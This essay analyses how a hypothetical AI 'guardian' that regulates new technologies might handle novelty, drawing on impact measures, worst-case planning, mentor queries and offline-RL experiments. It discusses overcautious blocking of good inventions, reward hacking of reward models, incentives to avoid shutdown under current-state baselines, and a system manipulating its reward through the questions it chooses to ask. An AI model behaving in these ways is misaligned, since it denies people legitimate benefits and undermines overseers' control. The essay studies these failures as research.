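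The same incentive would be horrifying in a guardian. If the guardian earned a reward for stopping an epidemic, the people it saved would be a lasting difference from the world without the guardian, so it would have a reason to let the disease return.

Turner and colleagues therefore introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. An agent with this baseline is penalized for a change only once, when it makes the change, so it has no reason to reverse the change later. The methods that did best in both sets of experiments used this baseline.

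Turner and colleagues explain the assumption behind each baseline. Measuring from the starting state makes sense if someone has already arranged the world well, and the inaction baseline makes sense if the processes under way at the start will arrange it well. The stepwise baseline allows for people who keep rearranging the world in response to what the agent does, which is the most reasonable assumption for a society still deciding how to live.

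### The same baseline makes a poor guard

An agent that measures side effects against a baseline of inaction leaves people alone, but it also has no reason to protect them. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) explains that the baseline is meant to represent what happens by default, which may be neither safe nor effective. If the default turns out badly, that doesn't count as a side effect, because the agent didn't cause it.

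That paper proposes rewarding an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, but only compared with what would have been achievable under a baseline policy such as doing nothing. It proves that, in a predictable environment, an agent with no other task can't do better than to follow the baseline policy. This is reassuring for anyone who worries about interference, but it also means the safety measure won't make a guardian guard anything. Unless its task reward gives it some reason to act, a guardian can let a pathogen spread without losing any reward.

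In the discussion of *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, a forum post by Victoria Krakovna (Vika, 2020), a commenter asked whether an impact measure should treat a good default differently from a bad one, since killing someone by doing nothing feels different from not killing them. Krakovna replied that impact measures don't make such judgements. If someone dies while the agent is doing nothing, the death isn't part of the agent's impact.

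It is sensible to limit a cleaning robot's responsibilities this way. But people would build a guardian to prevent harms it didn't cause, so an impact measure can only supplement some other reason for acting. The designers would still have to give the guardian a task reward that covers unprecedented dangers, and the guardian's uncertainty about that reward caused the original problem.

Vika's post is about another weakness of the stepwise baseline. An agent that opens the door to go to the store has no incentive to close it, because the open door has become part of the default. Suppose a guardian permits a food additive and learns ten years later that it damages people's kidneys. The damage is already part of the default, so the impact measure gives the guardian no reason to withdraw its permission.

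Designers can reduce this problem by having the guardian predict the future with and without an action before it acts. It would then count any kidney damage it could foresee, but not damage it learned about only afterwards, which could be most of the damage if the substance is unprecedented.

Later work has improved the penalty more than the baseline. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on the method of Turner and colleagues and adjusts the strength of the penalty during operation, with a guarantee on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. Designers would then not have to guess a value for c. However, the underlying method still measures impact from a baseline action. A guarantee about a long-run rate also suits frequent, small mistakes better than a single release that nobody can reverse.

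### What counts as doing nothing

The no-intervention guardian relies on a prediction of what would happen if it did nothing, and that depends on the law. If people may release anything unless the guardian objects, the prediction includes the release, but if they need a permit first, it doesn't. Under a permit law, the guardian therefore gives a value of zero to the world without the invention, and issues a permit only if releasing the invention is better under every hypothesis. Requiring permits would make a no-intervention guardian behave very much like a starting-world guardian, even though its program stayed the same.

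The own-acts guardian's behaviour also depends on the legal system. If hospitals need its permission to use artificial wombs, granting the first permit would be an unprecedented act by the guardian, so it refuses. Someone who assessed either guardian under one legal system could be badly wrong about how it would behave under another.

Even without permits, "doing nothing" can mean different things. Krakovna and colleagues define it as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. They mention an earlier proposal, by Armstrong and Levinstein, to compare the world with one in which nobody ever switched the agent on. For a robot in a sushi restaurant, the difference is small. But suppose every country closed its drug regulator after the guardian took over. Switching the guardian off today would leave nobody to check new drugs, whereas if it had never been switched on,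 the regulators would still be checking them and blocking some.

A guardian that compares its actions with what would happen if it were switched off might therefore allow a drug that the old regulators would have rejected. Comparing with a world that never had a guardian avoids this mistake, but that world becomes harder to imagine every year, and after a century nobody could say confidently which drugs its regulators would have approved.

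Doing nothing can also be a very low standard. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving a car along a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if a guardian running a quarantine stopped work, the disease would escape, and even careless handling of the samples would look harmless by comparison.

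In a comment on Vika's post, Turner suggests training a simpler policy to represent what should normally happen and measuring deviations from it. A guardian's designers could use a competent regulator's routine practice as that baseline. This should work for ordinary medicines, but regulators have no routine practice for copied digital minds. The designers would have to invent one, and the guardian's judgment would depend on what they invented.

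An assessor can test how much the default affects the guardian's verdict by describing the same invention in several ways. In one version the inventor asks for a permit, in another the guardian can only object, and in a third the invention has been in use for a year. The inventor's conduct and the cost of withdrawing the invention should be the same in each version, as far as possible. If the verdict still changes, the guardian is responding to the default rather than to what the invention does.

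### Would worldwide prevention count as a novelty too?

A defender of the starting-world guardian could object that it wouldn't block anything on a large scale. No AI system has ever stopped a line of research across the whole world, so a guardian that avoids novel states should avoid doing this.

The objection is partly right. The three cases favored blocking too much by assuming that it adds no unseen features. Suppose instead that worldwide prevention adds one, with a weight between −9 and 9. Blocking now scores −9 in the worst case, not 0. The guardian chooses the option with the better worst case, so it allows the gene therapy, which scores −1, but still blocks artificial wombs, at −15, and citizenship for copies, at −29.

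A result by Cohen and Hutter supports the objection more strongly. They prove that as the pessimism level approaches 1, the chance that the agent ever takes an action its mentor would never take in the same situation approaches 0. If the mentors would never close every laboratory working on a given problem, a sufficiently pessimistic guardian almost certainly wouldn't either.

But both arguments fail if the guardian has already held such powers in training. Designers would be reckless to give worldwide authority to a system that had never practised using it, even in simulation. After that practice, prevention is a familiar feature, and the designers' proxy has given the guardian some information about its value. If mentors block inventions during training, the guardian also learns that mentors do this.

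The starting point can have the same effect. If the surveillance and the means of enforcement were in place when the guardian took charge, they are part of both φ(start) and φ(block), so they cancel out of the comparison and blocking again scores 0. The objection therefore protects people only from a guardian that has to acquire its powers, but a guardian by definition already has authority.

A guardian can also prevent many things without unusual powers. Regulators reject applications all the time, so it can keep artificial wombs out of hospitals with an ordinary refusal. Finding a hidden laboratory that is making a pathogen, however, may take surveillance and force of a kind that the guardian never used in training. Naiff and Goel give the example of restraining a person who, according to the agent's model, might commit a crime. They think a low-impact agent should avoid this because the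 impact is high, while the value is debatable and perhaps slightly positive.

A guardian with this restraint would stop a hospital that applied for a permit but hesitate to stop a terrorist who never applied. Because it fears taking unprecedented steps to stop harm, it would be less able to prevent deliberate misuse while still blocking many useful inventions.

### What happens once everything is new

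A guardian can't keep the world as it was, even if it blocks every invention. Populations grow, rivers move, and people change their minds about religion. After a few decades, every option the guardian has will include something absent from its training. A rule of avoiding novelty might then stop working, since no option would satisfy it.

Whether it collapses depends on how the score counts novelty that the guardian can't remove. Suppose the world has gained ten lasting new features since training, each with a possible weight as low as −9, and their weights are independent of everything else. In the worst case, they lower every option's score by 90. The world as it is scores −90, and with the gene therapy it scores −91. The ten features lower both scores equally, so the guardian still blocks the therapy.

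The rule stops distinguishing between options if the score has a lower limit and every option reaches it. This happened in the sushi restaurant with a penalty that depended only on whether the agent could still get back to the starting state. The agent couldn't get back whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum, and the agent behaved much as it would have with no penalty. Cohen and Hutter's agent has a similar limit, since it hands over to the mentor once every plan has a worst case of zero.

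More worryingly, the guardian may be able to reverse some of the drift. Suppose it can undo four of the ten new features, which would raise the worst case from −90 to −54. It would then undo them unless their known benefits were worth more than 36. One of the four might be a form of marriage that spread while the guardian was still learning to recognise it. Even if the people in these marriages were entirely happy, the guardian would have a reason to restore the old arrangement.

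Naiff and Goel warn against long-term reversals of this kind when the agent is undoing its own past actions. Other people may have made decisions that depend on the change, so undoing it long afterwards can do severe harm. The warning applies at least as much to changes that people made themselves. For example, a married couple may have had children and bought a house by the time the guardian decides that their marriage departs from its training.

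Designers could avoid this by moving the point of comparison forward, for example by setting the value of the present world to zero every January. The guardian would then have no reason to restore the past. Anything that got past it during the previous year, good or bad, would become part of the world it protects. It would still block the next invention, because moving the point of comparison doesn't remove its doubts about new things.

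A moving point of comparison also affects how the guardian treats its own position. In the discussion of Vika's post, Turner likes comparing with the current state but reports that it gives an agent strong incentives to avoid shutdown. The agent is running now and could keep running, so being switched off counts as a very large change. A worst-case guardian that measured from the present would accept losing its authority only if every one of its hypotheses favoured the loss.

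## Testing whether a system rejects good novelty along with bad

The verdicts in the last few sections follow from published rules and invented numbers. A real guardian may behave differently, because its designers will have approximated the rules and its features will be messier than a single unseen weight. An assessor therefore has to give it new things to judge and count its mistakes.

The guardian can wrongly accept a harmful novelty or wrongly refuse a good one. The Lavaland experiment could reveal only wrongful acceptances.

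### How to run the test

The assessor collects pairs of new things, one good and one harmful, that differ from the guardian's training data by about the same amount. A pair might be a painkiller and a nerve poison from a chemical family missing from that data. If the harmful cases were all stranger than the good ones, a guardian could get a perfect score by measuring only strangeness.

Each case should come with evidence, such as the results of animal trials, that would let a competent person tell a new painkiller from a new poison. Without it, the guardian could only guess, and refusing both would be reasonable. The assessor should also include familiar things, because a guardian that blocks 40% of ordinary, well-tested medicines is rejecting them for some reason other than novelty.

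The assessor then runs the same cases at several strengths of pessimism, from none up to the strength the designers intend to use, and changes nothing else. Here are some invented results for 100 harmful and 100 good novelties.

| Strength of pessimism | Harmful novelties allowed | Good novelties blocked | Good allowed minus harmful allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 5 | 65 |
| Mild | 12 | 15 | 73 |
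| Strong | 3 | 60 | 37 |
| Maximum | 0 | 100 | 0 |

If the assessor counted only harms, every increase in pessimism would look like an improvement, and maximum pessimism, which blocks everything, would look perfect. The last column roughly measures how well the guardian tells good novelty from harmful novelty. Mild pessimism improves this ability, but more pessimism makes it worse.

In practice, far fewer than half of all applications would be harmful. If 10 in every 1,000 were, moving from no pessimism to strong pessimism would stop about three more harmful applications and block about 545 more good ones. Whether that is worthwhile also depends on how severe the harms would be, since one of the three might cause a pandemic.

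The test is also better at revealing excessive caution than at proving safety. Sixty wrongful refusals in 100 cases are clear evidence of a problem. But a guardian with no wrongful acceptances in 100 independent cases could still have a true wrongful acceptance rate of nearly 3%, at 95% confidence. That is far too high if a single mistake could be a catastrophe.

The closest experiments, from 2025 and 2026, concern simulated robots, a simulated shop and a language model that answers test questions. The novelty they test is an unusual answer or an untried action. None of the systems had to judge a new technology or institution, so we can't use their numbers to predict a guardian's error rates, but the experiments help show which parts of a cautious design lead to which mistakes.

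### Penalising unfamiliar answers

One common way to get better answers from a language model is to have it write many answers to the same question and return the one that a reward model scores highest. A reward model is a second network trained to predict how good people would find an answer. With more candidates, the winner is more likely to be an odd answer that the reward model overrates, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

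*From Curiosity to Caution* tries to prevent it by subtracting a penalty:

cautious score = reward model's score − λ × unfamiliarity

The researchers measured an answer's unfamiliarity by how badly a small network predicted the reward model's internal features, the numbers that model computes on the way to a score. They trained the network on typical answers, so it should predict well for similar answers and badly for odd ones. The method reverses an older technique that rewards an agent for prediction errors so that it will explore.

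In the experiment, a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote up to 512 candidate answers to each question. The researchers trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but also tested it on MATH-500, which has harder maths problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, which has reasoning tasks outside maths. The table gives the accuracy with 512 candidates, followed by the best accuracy with any number of candidates.

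| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% (best 79.3%) | 80.3% (best 81.3%) | 81.1% (best 82.6%) |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% (best 11.5%) | 11.9% (best 13.6%) | 10.1% (best 12.3%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% (best 17.3%) | 22.1% (best 22.9%) | 11.0% (best 18.5%) |

The penalty helped on all three tests. On the two harder ones, the system did best when it picked the most familiar-looking answer and didn't use the reward model's scores. According to the paper, the reward model becomes unreliable on problems much harder than those it was trained on, and gives high scores to answers that only look good. This supports caution by showing that choosing familiar answers can work better than relying on a misleading score.

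Accuracy falls both when a system chooses an unfamiliar wrong answer and when it rejects an unfamiliar right answer for a familiar wrong one, so it doesn't show how often each mistake happens. The 9.6-point gain on GSM8K could mean that the penalty corrected the answers to 9.6% of questions and made none wrong, or that it corrected 20% and made 10.4% wrong. Someone assessing a guardian would need to know both percentages.

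The system also had to return one of its candidates rather than reject them all. Since every candidate answered the same question, anything strange about the question would tend to raise the penalty for all of them. A guardian choosing between a new medicine and no new medicine is in a harder position, because only one of its options is strange.

The paper also proves, for a simplified model, that the penalty improves the choice of answer when there are many candidates. The proof assumes that the true reward depends only on features that the reward model already scores correctly, so an unfamiliar feature can cause scoring errors but can't make an answer better. Because this assumption excludes good novelties such as the pot of gold, a designer can't use the proof to estimate how many of them the penalty would reject.

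### How the measure of unfamiliarity changes the result

The researchers also varied the strength of the penalty on GSM8K and compared two measures of unfamiliarity. One was the error in predicting the reward model's features. The other, an older method, was the error in predicting the output of a network with random parameters. The table shows accuracy with 512 candidates as the penalty's weight goes from 0, where only the reward model counts, to 1, where only the penalty does.

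| Weight on the penalty | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's features | 71.2% | 72.5% | 76.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| Random network | 71.2% | 71.3% | 72.1% | 73.1% | 74.9% | 72.9% |

At a weight of 0.8, accuracy was 81.0% with the reward model's features and 74.9% with the random network. As the weight of the random network's penalty rose from 0 to 1, the best accuracy at any number of candidates fell from 78.9% to 77.0%, which suggests that the penalty was rejecting good answers as well as bad ones. The researchers conclude that a measure of unfamiliarity must use features that matter to the task.

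An assessor who tried only the random network would have concluded that pessimism does little good at any strength. So the test of a guardian should vary the measure of unfamiliarity as well as the strength of pessimism. For new drugs, one measure could compare molecular structures and another effects on the body.

Even the better measure may respond to the wrong thing. In one of the paper's examples, the answer that the reward model ranked first among 1,000 was long and wrong, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct answer from 976th place to first. But the wrong answer also lacked the required line for the final result, which, according to the paper, was probably why it looked unfamiliar. A correct answer without that line might have dropped just as far. Likewise, a guardian might refuse a good proposal because it isn't written like the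 proposals in the training data.

Improving the predictor can also make the system less accurate. Larger predictors matched the reward model's features more closely, but the system's accuracy with 512 candidates was 78.4% or 80.2% with them, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% with the smaller ones. The larger predictors predicted odd answers too well, so those answers no longer stood out.

The researchers call an earlier method by Huang and colleagues overly conservative. That method keeps the system's choices statistically close to the language model's ordinary answers, which the researchers say blocks "genuinely better responses that are slightly out-of-distribution". They argue that it penalises every unusual answer equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about it.

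This is very close to the worry about guardians, but the evidence for it is indirect. The earlier method kept accuracy from falling as the number of candidates grew, yet it struggled to beat the ordinary method when the ordinary method used its best number of candidates. We would expect this result if the earlier method rejected better answers, but it doesn't measure how many were rejected.

### An untried option that may be better

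A small experiment in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* comes closer to the two-sided test. An agent has records from one slot machine, which pays out half the time, and none from a second machine. It then plays 100 times. The researchers made the second machine worse than the first in some runs and better in others, and they varied the penalty for uncertainty.

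The agent was about ten times as uncertain about the untried machine as about the known one. With a strong enough penalty, it always played the known machine, however good the other one was. Without a penalty, it tried the other machine and then stayed with whichever seemed better. The agent without a penalty did slightly worse than the cautious one when the untried machine was bad and much better when it was good.

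Suppose the agent tries the second machine five times. If that machine pays out 10% of the time, the agent misses two payouts on average. If it pays out 90% of the time, an agent that never tries it misses 40 payouts over the 100 plays. The comparison favours trying things because a bad play can lose only one payout. The result would be very different if one play could end the game, and according to the paper, designers can bring the penalties back where safety is critical.

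The researchers then built an agent called NEUBAY for simulated robots that learn from recorded movements. It plans for the average over 100 learned models of the world, with no penalty for uncertainty. It still uses uncertainty to decide when to end an imagined course of events, stopping once its models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the records. The researchers also tested it with added uncertainty penalties of different strengths. Higher scores are better.

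| Task | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, hopping and walking | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| The same, with less varied records | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Handling objects | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Finding a way through a maze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

A weak penalty made little difference to the first group of tasks but ruined performance in the maze. Results also varied widely within each group, which the averages don't show. On one set of hopping records, a penalty nearly doubled the score, from 54.2 to 105.8. Scores on two other sets of records also rose substantially, but each of the three sets needed a different penalty strength.

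This doesn't show that agents should do without pessimism. The best rival methods, which were mostly pessimistic, averaged higher than NEUBAY on all four benchmarks, scoring 83.6 against 80.1 on the first and 64.9 against 28.8 over the full set of mazes. NEUBAY set new records on only 7 of the 33 datasets.

NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets that recorded poor behaviour and 5 of the 7 that recorded middling but fairly varied behaviour, compared with only 3 of the 15 that recorded middling, narrow behaviour. Heavy penalties significantly worsened its results on 6 of 8 datasets of poor behaviour. An agent that learns from poor examples has to act differently from them to improve, which the penalty discourages. A guardian trained on a society with serious faults would have the same difficulty.

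The researchers tuned two of NEUBAY's settings for each dataset by checking how well the robot performed in the true environment. A guardian's designers could not do the same, because they could not run the world under several guardians and keep the one that worked best.

### When copying the past works better

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) simulates a shop that has 30 perishable items to sell over 20 periods. In each period the shop picks one of ten prices while demand moves between four levels, and each item left at the end costs it $2. Several methods learned a pricing policy from 500 recorded runs by an earlier seller, and Rawat compared each policy with the best possible one.

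Three pessimistic methods earned between 91.8% and 92.6% of the best possible return. A method without protection earned 24.7%, because it overvalued actions missing from the records and the errors compounded. But a method that only imitated the earlier seller earned 96.8%. That seller had already set nearly ideal prices, so the pessimistic methods lost more than they gained by departing from those prices.

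The comparison with imitation shows that the shop would have done better to carry on as before. An assessor who compared pessimism only with the unprotected method would miss this and call pessimism a great success. A test of a guardian should therefore also compare it with a version that just repeats past decisions. If that version does better, the guardian's reasoning about new things isn't yet worth having.

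The ranking depended on how Rawat set up the shop. When each leftover item cost $10 instead of $2, all the methods fell to between 48% and 53% of the best possible return. The ideal policy lowers prices near the deadline if too much stock remains, but the earlier seller's prices depended on demand alone. Protection against bad novelty was not enough when doing well required pricing that the records rarely contained.

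Pessimism was also difficult to tune. For one method, Rawat tried pessimism strengths of 5, 2, 0.5 and 0.1 and used 0.1, because larger values made the method copy the recorded price in most situations. He warns that the right value can differ by orders of magnitude between problems.

Another method considered only prices that were common enough in the records. It did about as well as the other pessimistic methods, but fell to 25.6% once the earlier seller chose prices at random 90% of the time. Nearly every price was then in the records, so the rule excluded almost nothing. A guardian that trusted anything with a precedent could fail in the same way, since human history has precedents for many terrible things.

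Rawat also works through a very small example that amounts to a wrongful refusal. An engine has low or high mileage, and its owner can keep or replace it. The records contain 40 examples each of keeping a low-mileage engine, replacing a low-mileage engine and keeping a high-mileage engine. They contain no examples of replacing a high-mileage engine, which is the right choice.

| At high mileage | True value | Unprotected estimate | Pessimistic estimate |
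|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the engine | 4.079 | 1.999 | 2.000 |
| Replace the engine | 4.310 | 0.000 | −2.779 |

Both methods keep the worn-out engine. The unprotected method does so because it happens to give a missing action the value zero. The margin in favor of keeping the engine is about 4.8 under the pessimistic method, compared with 2.0 under the unprotected one, so the pessimistic method's choice is harder to reverse. Its estimate of −2.779 depends on a small technical constant, without which the penalty would lower the value without limit.

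The records include both replacement and high mileage, but not together. The assessor's test cases should therefore include new combinations of familiar things, such as an existing medicine used for a different disease, as well as entirely new things.

### Whether caution survives further training

Designers will probably keep training a guardian after its first assessment. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) claims that conservative training at the start makes reward hacking worse later. "Conservative" here means staying close to an earlier version of the model, which is different from planning for the worst case.

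The researchers trained three versions of a language model, Qwen3-14B, to favour the better of two answers, as rated by another AI model. The versions differed in whether the training included a weak, medium or strong pull towards the original model. The researchers then trained each version further to score highly on an imperfect reward model, while checking its true accuracy on GSM8K. Their measure of damage adds up the periods when the reward model's score had risen more from its starting value than true accuracy had. It came to 31.1 for the weak pull, 43.0 for the medium and 145.8 for the strong.

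If this held generally, a guardian that passed its first test because of its caution might become unsafe faster than a bolder one. But the evidence is weak. With only three versions, the damage would increase in this order by chance one time in six. The strength of the pull also set a penalty in the later training, so the versions differed in both stages.

The measure of damage is also doubtful. For most of the training, true accuracy had grown more than the reward model's score, which is the opposite of reward hacking, and the measure excludes those periods. In the version with the weak pull, the gap in favor of true accuracy reached about three million, probably because the calculation divided by a starting accuracy close to zero.

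Sahoo and colleagues attribute the result to a strong pull making the model's answers less varied. But their measure of variety was almost the same for all three versions, and the proof in their appendix implies that a stronger pull increases variety. Their paper is a good reason to repeat the test after every round of training, but it does little to justify making a guardian less cautious.

### Finding cases for a guardian

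GSM8K has an answer key, and a computer can calculate the best policy for a simulated shop. For new technologies and institutions, the assessor has to find cases where someone knows the right verdict.

The designers could train a copy of the guardian only on records that end in 1900, then ask it about later developments such as antibiotics, leaded petrol, a national health service and nerve gas. This would be hard with a guardian built on a modern language model, because knowledge of later events is spread throughout the text such models learn from. The test would also have fairly few major reforms to draw on, and because no catastrophe has ended civilization, its harmful cases would be milder than those a guardian most needs to stop.

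Invented cases avoid some of these problems. The assessor can simulate a society, introduce a substance or custom whose effects are fixed in advance, and produce as many variations as needed. But these cases can be no stranger than what the assessor can imagine.

Social forms may be wrongly labeled as good or harmful in the test. An assessor in 1850 might have labeled votes for women as harmful, and people today may be making similar mistakes. People from several countries and traditions should label the cases independently, and the assessor should report disputed cases separately. A guardian that hesitates only over reforms that thoughtful people dispute has a much milder fault than one that also refuses antibiotics.

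## Giving the guardian ways to approve new things

If a guardian fails the test by refusing good novelties, its designers can lower its pessimism, but it will then let more harmful ones through. They need a way to help it tell good novelties from harmful ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key. Designers can also have the guardian carry its concepts into new settings, combine its hypotheses less harshly, run small trials, or block only the harms the designers have named.

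### Asking the designers

In ordinary IRD, the agent learns only from the proxy that Alice finally chooses. Active inverse reward design, proposed by Mindermann and colleagues, has her make a series of small choices instead. Each time, the agent shows her a few candidate reward functions, and she picks the one that produces the behaviour she likes best in training. The agent then updates its posterior with the IRD formula. This also takes much less computation, because Z(w) covers only the few candidates shown.

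Alice's flight assistant couldn't tell how much she minded overnight flights. The active version can offer her two reward functions, one that would book a $6 overnight flight and one that would book an $8 daytime flight. She wouldn't normally buy either, but choosing the $8 flight reveals that she dislikes flying overnight. The agent can learn far more from comparisons of inferior options than from asking for the best one. If a perfectly reliable designer picks a favourite from five candidates, there are only 5 possible answers, while comparing the candidates in pairs can reveal any of 120 complete rankings.

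The agent picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

gain = uncertainty about her answer − average uncertainty if the agent knew the true reward

If the agent thinks Alice is equally likely to give either of two answers, and knowing her true reward would settle which, the question is worth one bit. If she would choose her answer by tossing a coin whatever her true reward, both terms equal one bit and the question is worth nothing. A guardian would need to change this criterion because it does not measure what is at stake, so a question about the colour of police uniforms could have a higher information gain than one about a pathogen.

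Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, choosing among 100 flights and moving around a 10-by-10 grid of hot and cold objects. After as few as five small questions, even ones picked at random, the agent did better in new environments than with repeated use of ordinary IRD. Questions picked for their information gain did better still. But the designers were simulated and made mistakes in exactly the way the agent assumed they would, and real designers may be less predictable.

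The questions also concern a single training environment, so the agent can't learn from Alice's answers what she thinks of anything absent from it, such as lava. Liampas tried to solve this in 2023 by basing the questions on environments the agent meets while in use. The agent collects these environments into batches, asks the same question about each environment in a batch, and carries what it learns over to the next. While it is unsure, it uses one of the cautious planners described earlier.

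In one experiment, each new batch introduced features that had been zero in all earlier batches. The agent asked two questions per batch, in five environments each, and so received ten answers. It reached optimal performance after about 40 answers, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. While the agent was very unsure, the variance of the cautious planner's rewards was almost half that of a planner that ignored risk.

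Forty answers is encouragingly few. But a program that knew the true reward gave them, and the agent's hypotheses already allowed for each new feature before it appeared. A guardian's hypotheses may not allow for something that nobody imagined.

Liampas also tried getting one answer for a whole batch, but the agent stayed uncertain. A single answer is ambiguous because the same reward function can be the best in some environments and the worst in others. A guardian that asked people whether they approve of gene editing would have the same problem, so it would have to ask more questions about particular uses.

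### Asking before an irreversible step

Liampas's agent asks about a new feature only after encountering it, which is too late if the first encounter does permanent damage. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no evidence about which is which. It can't learn by trial and error because it can't undo its first choice.

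Their agent can ask a mentor for help, as Cohen and Hutter's can. At each step it works out its default action, then looks for earlier cases in which the mentor took that action. If the nearest such case is similar enough to the present one, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do.

A guardian with this rule would need a similar precedent either to permit a medicine or to refuse it. It would therefore ask about an unfamiliar medicine, whereas a worst-case planner would refuse it. This is an improvement if someone has time to answer.

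A guardian that asks a mentor for help may have to ask very often. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that in general an agent either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless, the rate of asking can fall towards zero while the agent becomes almost as safe as its mentor. The 2025 paper extends this result to agents that also have to earn a high reward.

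The rate may fall extremely slowly, however. Leaving out constant factors, the 2025 paper's bound on the share of steps at which its safety-only agent asks is

T^(−1/(2n + 2))

where T is the total number of steps and n is the number of dimensions in the description of a situation. Over a million steps, this comes to about 3% with one dimension, 53% with ten and 93% with a hundred. To get the share down to 10% with ten dimensions would take 10²² steps, which at one step a second is more than 10,000 times the age of the universe. This is an upper limit, so a real agent might ask much less. But a guardian that described a society in only ten numbers would miss nearly everything that matters, so its designers shouldn't count on the questions drying up.

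The method also relies on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it must be nearly as safe in a similar one, and the possible difference in safety must shrink in proportion to the distance between the two situations. Their example is a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carries about the same cancer risk as a 3.1 mm spot. The agent needs only a way to measure how far a new case is from the old ones, but a bad measure would be dangerous. Methanol differs from the alcohol in wine by only one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms, but it can blind people. A guardian that measured distance by molecular structure might approve it as a drink without asking anyone.

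The guarantee compares the agent with its mentor, so a guardian whose mentors refuse every new thing may learn to do the same. Plaut and colleagues describe a more hopeful 2019 result by Kosoy, in which the agent eventually does as well as possible even with a mediocre mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of choosing the best one. But the result covers only a finite number of states and hypotheses.

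All this assumes that the mentor has an answer to give. In the proofs, the mentor has one fixed action for each situation, but people facing something unprecedented may have no settled view and may give a different answer next week.

### Carrying concepts into a new world

Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for cases where the concepts behind a goal break down as the world changes. He proposes a remedy called concept extrapolation. The system first works out the different things its goal could now mean, then chooses between them, usually with human help, or finds a cautious compromise.

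One of his examples is a program meant to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. It had learned to look for chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat a collapsed lung, so it was useless for diagnosis. A system that could extrapolate concepts would produce one detector for collapsed lungs and another for drains, and present both to its programmers, who would know immediately which one they wanted.

A guardian could do the same with the dying patient whose mind someone offers to continue on a computer. It would separate "a person is alive" from "a biological body is alive" and ask which one its designers cared about. If they said the person, it could approve the procedure without treating wₐ as possibly negative. This helps most when people have a clear preference that their earlier instructions left out.

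Armstrong also has a story in which people don't know the answer themselves. An AI system learns to run a company from examples of chief executives' good and bad decisions and their effects on the share price. It switches the company to making semi-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue, and hands out prototypes at the annual shareholders' meeting. It has planned everything that happens next. The public is appalled, the government bans further production and the company closes, but the shareholders now own the only such bears in existence. The bears bring them prestige, listen to them kindly and manage their social media very well.

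The system's goal has broken down in two places. First, the system stopped raising the share price and benefited the shareholders in another way. People could at least try to compare the value of the bears with the value of the lost shares. The second question, whether anyone should make such bears, is much harder. Armstrong is uncomfortable about the brain tissue, but notes that people already have relationships with pets. He would want to know whether the bears can suffer and what they want, and thinks he could decide either way.

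If the guardian asked people about the bears, their answers might depend on which comparison came to mind first. Someone who thinks of pets may approve, while someone who thinks of slavery probably won't. An assessor can check for this by presenting the same case to separate groups, with the comparisons in a different order for each group. If the majority answer differs between groups, the guardian shouldn't treat either answer as the designers' true reward.

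People extend their values to such cases by looking for analogies, trying to be consistent and asking why they cared about the old concept. Armstrong hopes that an AI system could learn to do this too, starting with frequent human feedback and continuing where people can no longer provide any. He warns that in the later stages, a system that can predict the answer to every question can choose its own reward by choosing what to ask. He suggests training it on examples of manipulative and honest questions, but a capable enough system could probably find an honest-looking question that led to whichever answer earned the most reward. It would be safer if the guardian didn't write its own questions.

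### Adding logarithms instead of taking the minimum

When nobody can choose between two reward hypotheses, the guardian has to act on both. Worst-case planning gives each of them something close to a veto. Armstrong mentions a milder combination, in which the agent maximizes

log R₁ + log R₂

where R₁ and R₂ are a plan's scores under the two hypotheses. This is the same as maximizing their product. Suppose the status quo scores 10 under both hypotheses, and a new technology scores 30 under one and 5 under the other. The minimum falls from 10 to 5, so a worst-case guardian refuses. The product rises from 100 to 150, so a guardian that adds logarithms accepts.

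It is still cautious, because the logarithm falls steeply near zero. If the second score were 3 instead of 5, the product would be 90 and the guardian would refuse, even though the average score would rise from 10 to 16.5.

Adding logarithms also encourages compromise. In Armstrong's example, a system trained on videos of happy people can't determine whether its task is to make people happy or to make videos of happy people. If it adds the logarithms, it does a lot of both. That is much better than filling the world with videos, but the system still uses a large part of its resources to make videos nobody asked for.

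The scores must be positive, since zero and negative numbers have no ordinary logarithm. The guardian's decision also depends on where the designers put zero. If they lower every score under the second hypothesis by 4, the status quo becomes (10, 6) and the technology (30, 1). The products are now 60 and 30, so the guardian refuses the technology. Changing the units of the scores under one hypothesis doesn't affect the decision, because it multiplies both products by the same number.

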